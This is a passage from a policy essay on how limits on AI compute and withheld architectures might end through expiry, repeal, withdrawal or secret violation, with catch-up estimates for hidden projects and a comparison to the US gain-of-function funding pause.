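| Expiry or repeal | Every lab that knows the design | Months, or at once after a use ban | Years for an expiry date, perhaps none for a court ruling |
| Gradual lifting | Every lab, a step at a time | Years | A published schedule |
| Open withdrawal | The party that withdraws | Months | A notice period at most |
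| Secret violation | The violator alone | Depends on its compute | None until somebody finds out |

Stein-Perlman lists several ways a limit on training compute could end suddenly. It could expire without being renewed, or a condition written into it could end it automatically. The government could repeal it because opinions about AI change, or because a foreign rival's success causes alarm, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in 1957. A court could also find it illegal.

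An expiry date gives the most warning, but it also lets every lab finish its code and small tests in time for the same day. The jump is therefore steeper than after a surprise repeal, although safety testers have had as long to prepare as the labs. A sudden ending is probably least dangerous when the condition for lifting the rule is a safety result, such as a reliable way to monitor looped models, because the rule has then achieved its purpose.

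A national rule can also become irrelevant while still in force. Stein-Perlman thinks very strict American regulation might cause labs to try to move abroad, or put American labs so far behind that the rule no longer affects the leading models. Foreign labs would then get the gain first.

Countries often withdraw openly from arms control agreements. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives two examples. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. A country that plans to withdraw from an AI agreement can choose when to leave, so it can get a withheld design ready before telling anyone.

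Whether a country wants to withdraw depends on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith illustrates this with a race between two countries. One of them thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so it has a strong reason to hold back too. If it expects the rival to rush, building superintelligence first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. Both countries could therefore prefer the agreement and still abandon it out of suspicion.

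A stored gain makes that suspicion worse, because whoever moves first can pull ahead faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which governments would ban some published algorithms, a defector could get a large advantage almost instantly by using all the banned techniques. A new architecture would take longer because it still needs a training run, but techniques that work on existing models could help that quickly.

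A secret violation gives the least warning. Carlsmith mentions the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme at many sites for years despite a convention banning such weapons. The convention had no effective means of verification. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force.

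### A secret project with a tenth of the compute

Carlsmith estimates how long a secret AI project would need to catch up with leaders who have stopped. Let f be the project's compute as a share of the leader's, and g the factor by which algorithms improve each year. The project reaches the frozen frontier after

t = log(1/f) / log(g) years

If compute needs halve every eight months, g is 2.83. A project with 10% of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, which take about 2.2 years. With 1%, it needs twice as many halvings, or about 4.4 years.

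The result depends heavily on g:

| Yearly improvement g | Project with 10% | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (cited rate for small-scale pretraining) | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2.83 (Carlsmith's figure) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 (top of the cited range) | 7 months | 14 months |

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The study used models released between 2023 and 2025 to measure how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each level of capability fell. A weighted average of the results gives a 60-fold fall per year, but the median is 16-fold. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

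A secret project would be attempting this kind of catch-up, so the high rates are relevant. But those rates come from years when thousands of people were working on the problem and many published their results. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause leaves fewer people working on capabilities and less compute for their experiments.

Designs that work best at large scale would also slow a small project. In the conference version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of the efficiency gain by 2023 that they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to innovations whose benefit grows with compute. But 1% of a frontier lab's compute is still far more than they used in their experiments, so this obstacle is smaller than it sounds.

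Automated AI research, leaks from legal labs and a stock of withheld designs would each shorten the time a project needs to catch up with the leader. Suppose a project with 10% of the leader's compute starts after three years of a rule against new architectures, when the withheld designs would make compute 2.2 times as effective. Once the project adopts them, its compute is worth 22% of the leader's, and it catches up in about 1.5 years instead of 2.2.

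A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate of how much compute China could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The smugglers evaded American export controls but did not face the inspections that a deal would bring.

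Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. Carlsmith's formula gives about four years for the same share, but for the easier goal of catching up with a frozen frontier. Plan A also heavily limits algorithmic progress.

The formula fits a general pause better than a ban on one kind of architecture, because the leaders keep improving under such a ban. If everyone's compute grows at the same rate and everyone shares the permitted improvements, a small violator gains on the leaders only through improvements in architecture, by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A violator that starts with 10% of the leaders' compute would need almost nine years to catch up.

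A leading lab that used a forbidden design on its own chips would be much more dangerous. It already has the compute, so it could get the whole gain from its next training run. Inspectors who count chips would see nothing unusual, because the lab would be using the same machines for the same time. They would have to read the code or hear from a whistleblower. The public learned about Astra's recurrent depth from an anonymous source, but no rule prohibited it, so OpenAI had less reason to hide it than a lab breaking a ban would.

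Countries may continue the research even if none of them intends to break the agreement on training. Carlsmith worries that if they can't verify each other's research, each will assume the others are secretly looking for better algorithms and do the same. Such a race would limit how long any restriction could last. It might also make countries leave early or never join.

### Why nobody can take an algorithm back

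In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each would be:

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |
| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips; untracked chip production; training spread over many sites; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
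| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer reasoning; dangerous models, whether developed, released or running on their own |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the contrast between chips and algorithms is convincing. Chips are physical objects from a few factories, so governments can count, unplug or destroy them, though Barnett thinks finding them all again after they had spread widely might be impossible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two methods from Plan A for making new chips easy to destroy. The United States and China could hold kill switches for each other's chips, or build their new data centres in third countries, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

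No such method exists for an architecture. Copying a design doesn't remove the original, and a researcher who has understood it can't give the knowledge back. Even if a government forbids its scientists to use what they know, it can't prove to a rival that they have forgotten it.

Finished models are almost as hard to recall. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines, so a developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it.

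The risk of theft is a serious drawback of use bans, which otherwise suit safety researchers best, because a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need to train one. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it.

Destroying chips when a deal collapses would slow everyone down but leave their knowledge of algorithms intact. Forethought warns that a defector could copy out its weights and algorithms before its data centres were destroyed, then rebuild with better AI designs than anyone had when the deal began.

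The side that discovered the cheating might also hesitate, because it would lose its own data centres. Plan A would give China about half as much compute as the United States by 2040. If both sides destroyed everything within reach and kept only their stored chips, China would have about a tenth as much. Forethought concludes that China might prefer to join a race.

Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. He also argues that governments should act early because nobody can see the points of no return in advance. For architectures, this argument favours ending the search before anyone finds a dangerous design. But a research ban, which leaves the least overhang, is also among the hardest restrictions to enforce.

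### Releasing the stock slowly

Stein-Perlman advises anyone who designs a ceiling on training to think about when it will end and what will follow. He prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety audits of training runs, to a ceiling that ends abruptly after a few years.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount. Everyone in the world could use the resulting models, so neither country would gain a lead from raising the ceiling.

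If a government sets a compute limit in FLOP, it may have to lower the limit as algorithms improve to keep capabilities rising slowly. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, algorithms improve 2.83-fold a year, and the government wants effective compute to grow only 1.5-fold a year. The government must then divide the limit by 1.9 each year, so after three years the limit is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit fixed at 10²⁵ would let effective compute grow 23-fold in the same time. Carlsmith similarly suggests tightening compute limits over time to account for better algorithms.

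A regulator could release a withheld architecture in the same way. Suppose the design needs a third as much compute to reach the same capability, and the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator permits the design but allows only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first model that uses it, so that model should be about as capable as the old ones. Testers can then study what the architecture changes without a big rise in capability at the same time. If the regulator raises the limit by 50% every four months, the lab is back at 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. For a scale-dependent design, the regulator would have to raise the limit more cautiously, because nobody would know the full gain in advance.

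The regulator could also make each step depend on evidence. In the domestic system Carlsmith describes, a company submits a safety case, a documented argument that its next step in development is safe. A neutral regulator examines it and keeps the company's secrets. Aviation and drug regulators already work roughly like this, without making aircraft or drugs themselves.

Approving new architectures is harder between rival countries. If an international body has to understand an American architecture before approving it, and some of the body's staff come from China or secretly work for China, the United States will assume that the design has leaked. A leak could speed up secret projects and shorten the time the restriction works. Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their research, but Carlsmith expects the leading country to find that very hard to accept.

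Carlsmith also wants the standard of evidence to depend on how well the restriction is working. If unapproved projects are catching up, it may be sensible to approve a design on weaker evidence. If a coalition stopped advancing its frontier and suspected a rival of hiding 1% of the leader's compute, it would lose its advantage in about four years at Carlsmith's rate. It should plan to release its withheld designs well before then.

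Forethought leans towards avoiding the stock altogether by having governments stop the growth in chips and let software improve slowly, rather than hold back software while chips accumulate. Governments could add chips later if this approach proved unsafe, whereas countries that had built thousands of data centres would be very reluctant to scrap them.

The drawback is that models might have to become smaller and use neuralese, which many people want to prevent by withholding architectures. Better software would also leak to secret projects. Forethought suggests limiting the damage by favouring scale-dependent algorithms.

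### When politics ends the restriction first

A release schedule works only as long as somebody enforces it. Forethought points out that presidents change and public support for a pause may fade. It also notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. A new government could abolish both the regulator and the schedule, and labs could then use any architectures still being withheld.

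Some safeguards make a sudden release more likely. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, as a way to stop an international authority from entrenching itself. But with such a clause, a single failed renewal vote could release the whole stock of withheld architectures.

No restriction can rule this out, but a well-designed one can keep the stored gain small throughout. Suppose a rolling rule lets labs use any architecture once it has been known for a year. If the gain grows 1.3-fold a year, the stored gain will be about 1.3-fold whenever the rule collapses. Under a complete ban, it would be 2.2-fold after three years and about 14-fold after ten. However, the rolling rule delays each architecture by only a year, so it gives safety researchers less time than a complete ban that held. The rolling rule is the better choice for anyone who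 doubts that a ban would hold.

A late collapse is worse if chips have also accumulated. Forethought estimates that Plan A would increase the world's compute about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year could take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040. A faster explosion could add much more to the risk of extinction if that risk would be 10% without a deal than if it would already be 99%.

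### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Stein-Perlman suggests asking how often similar restrictions have been evaded or suddenly reversed. One research restriction that ended in a controlled way was the US pause on funding for gain-of-function research, which alters viruses and can make them more dangerous. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals. It asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

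The pause affected about twenty projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted roughly half of them before the pause ended. The definition of what the pause covered was also open to interpretation. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that the agency was funding through the EcoHealth Alliance, and critics still dispute that decision.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, but the stopped work did not all resume at once. The Department of Health and Human Services had set up a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of each such project before funding it. By early 2019 the panel had approved two projects, both continuing bird-flu research the pause had interrupted. Critics objected that the panel worked in secret.

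This is encouraging for case-by-case approval, though AI would be harder to control this way. The government was paying for the virus research and could withhold the money, whereas AI companies pay for their own training runs and expect large profits from them. The pause also kept researchers from doing the experiments, so few finished results accumulated.

The panel did not settle the matter permanently either, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy.
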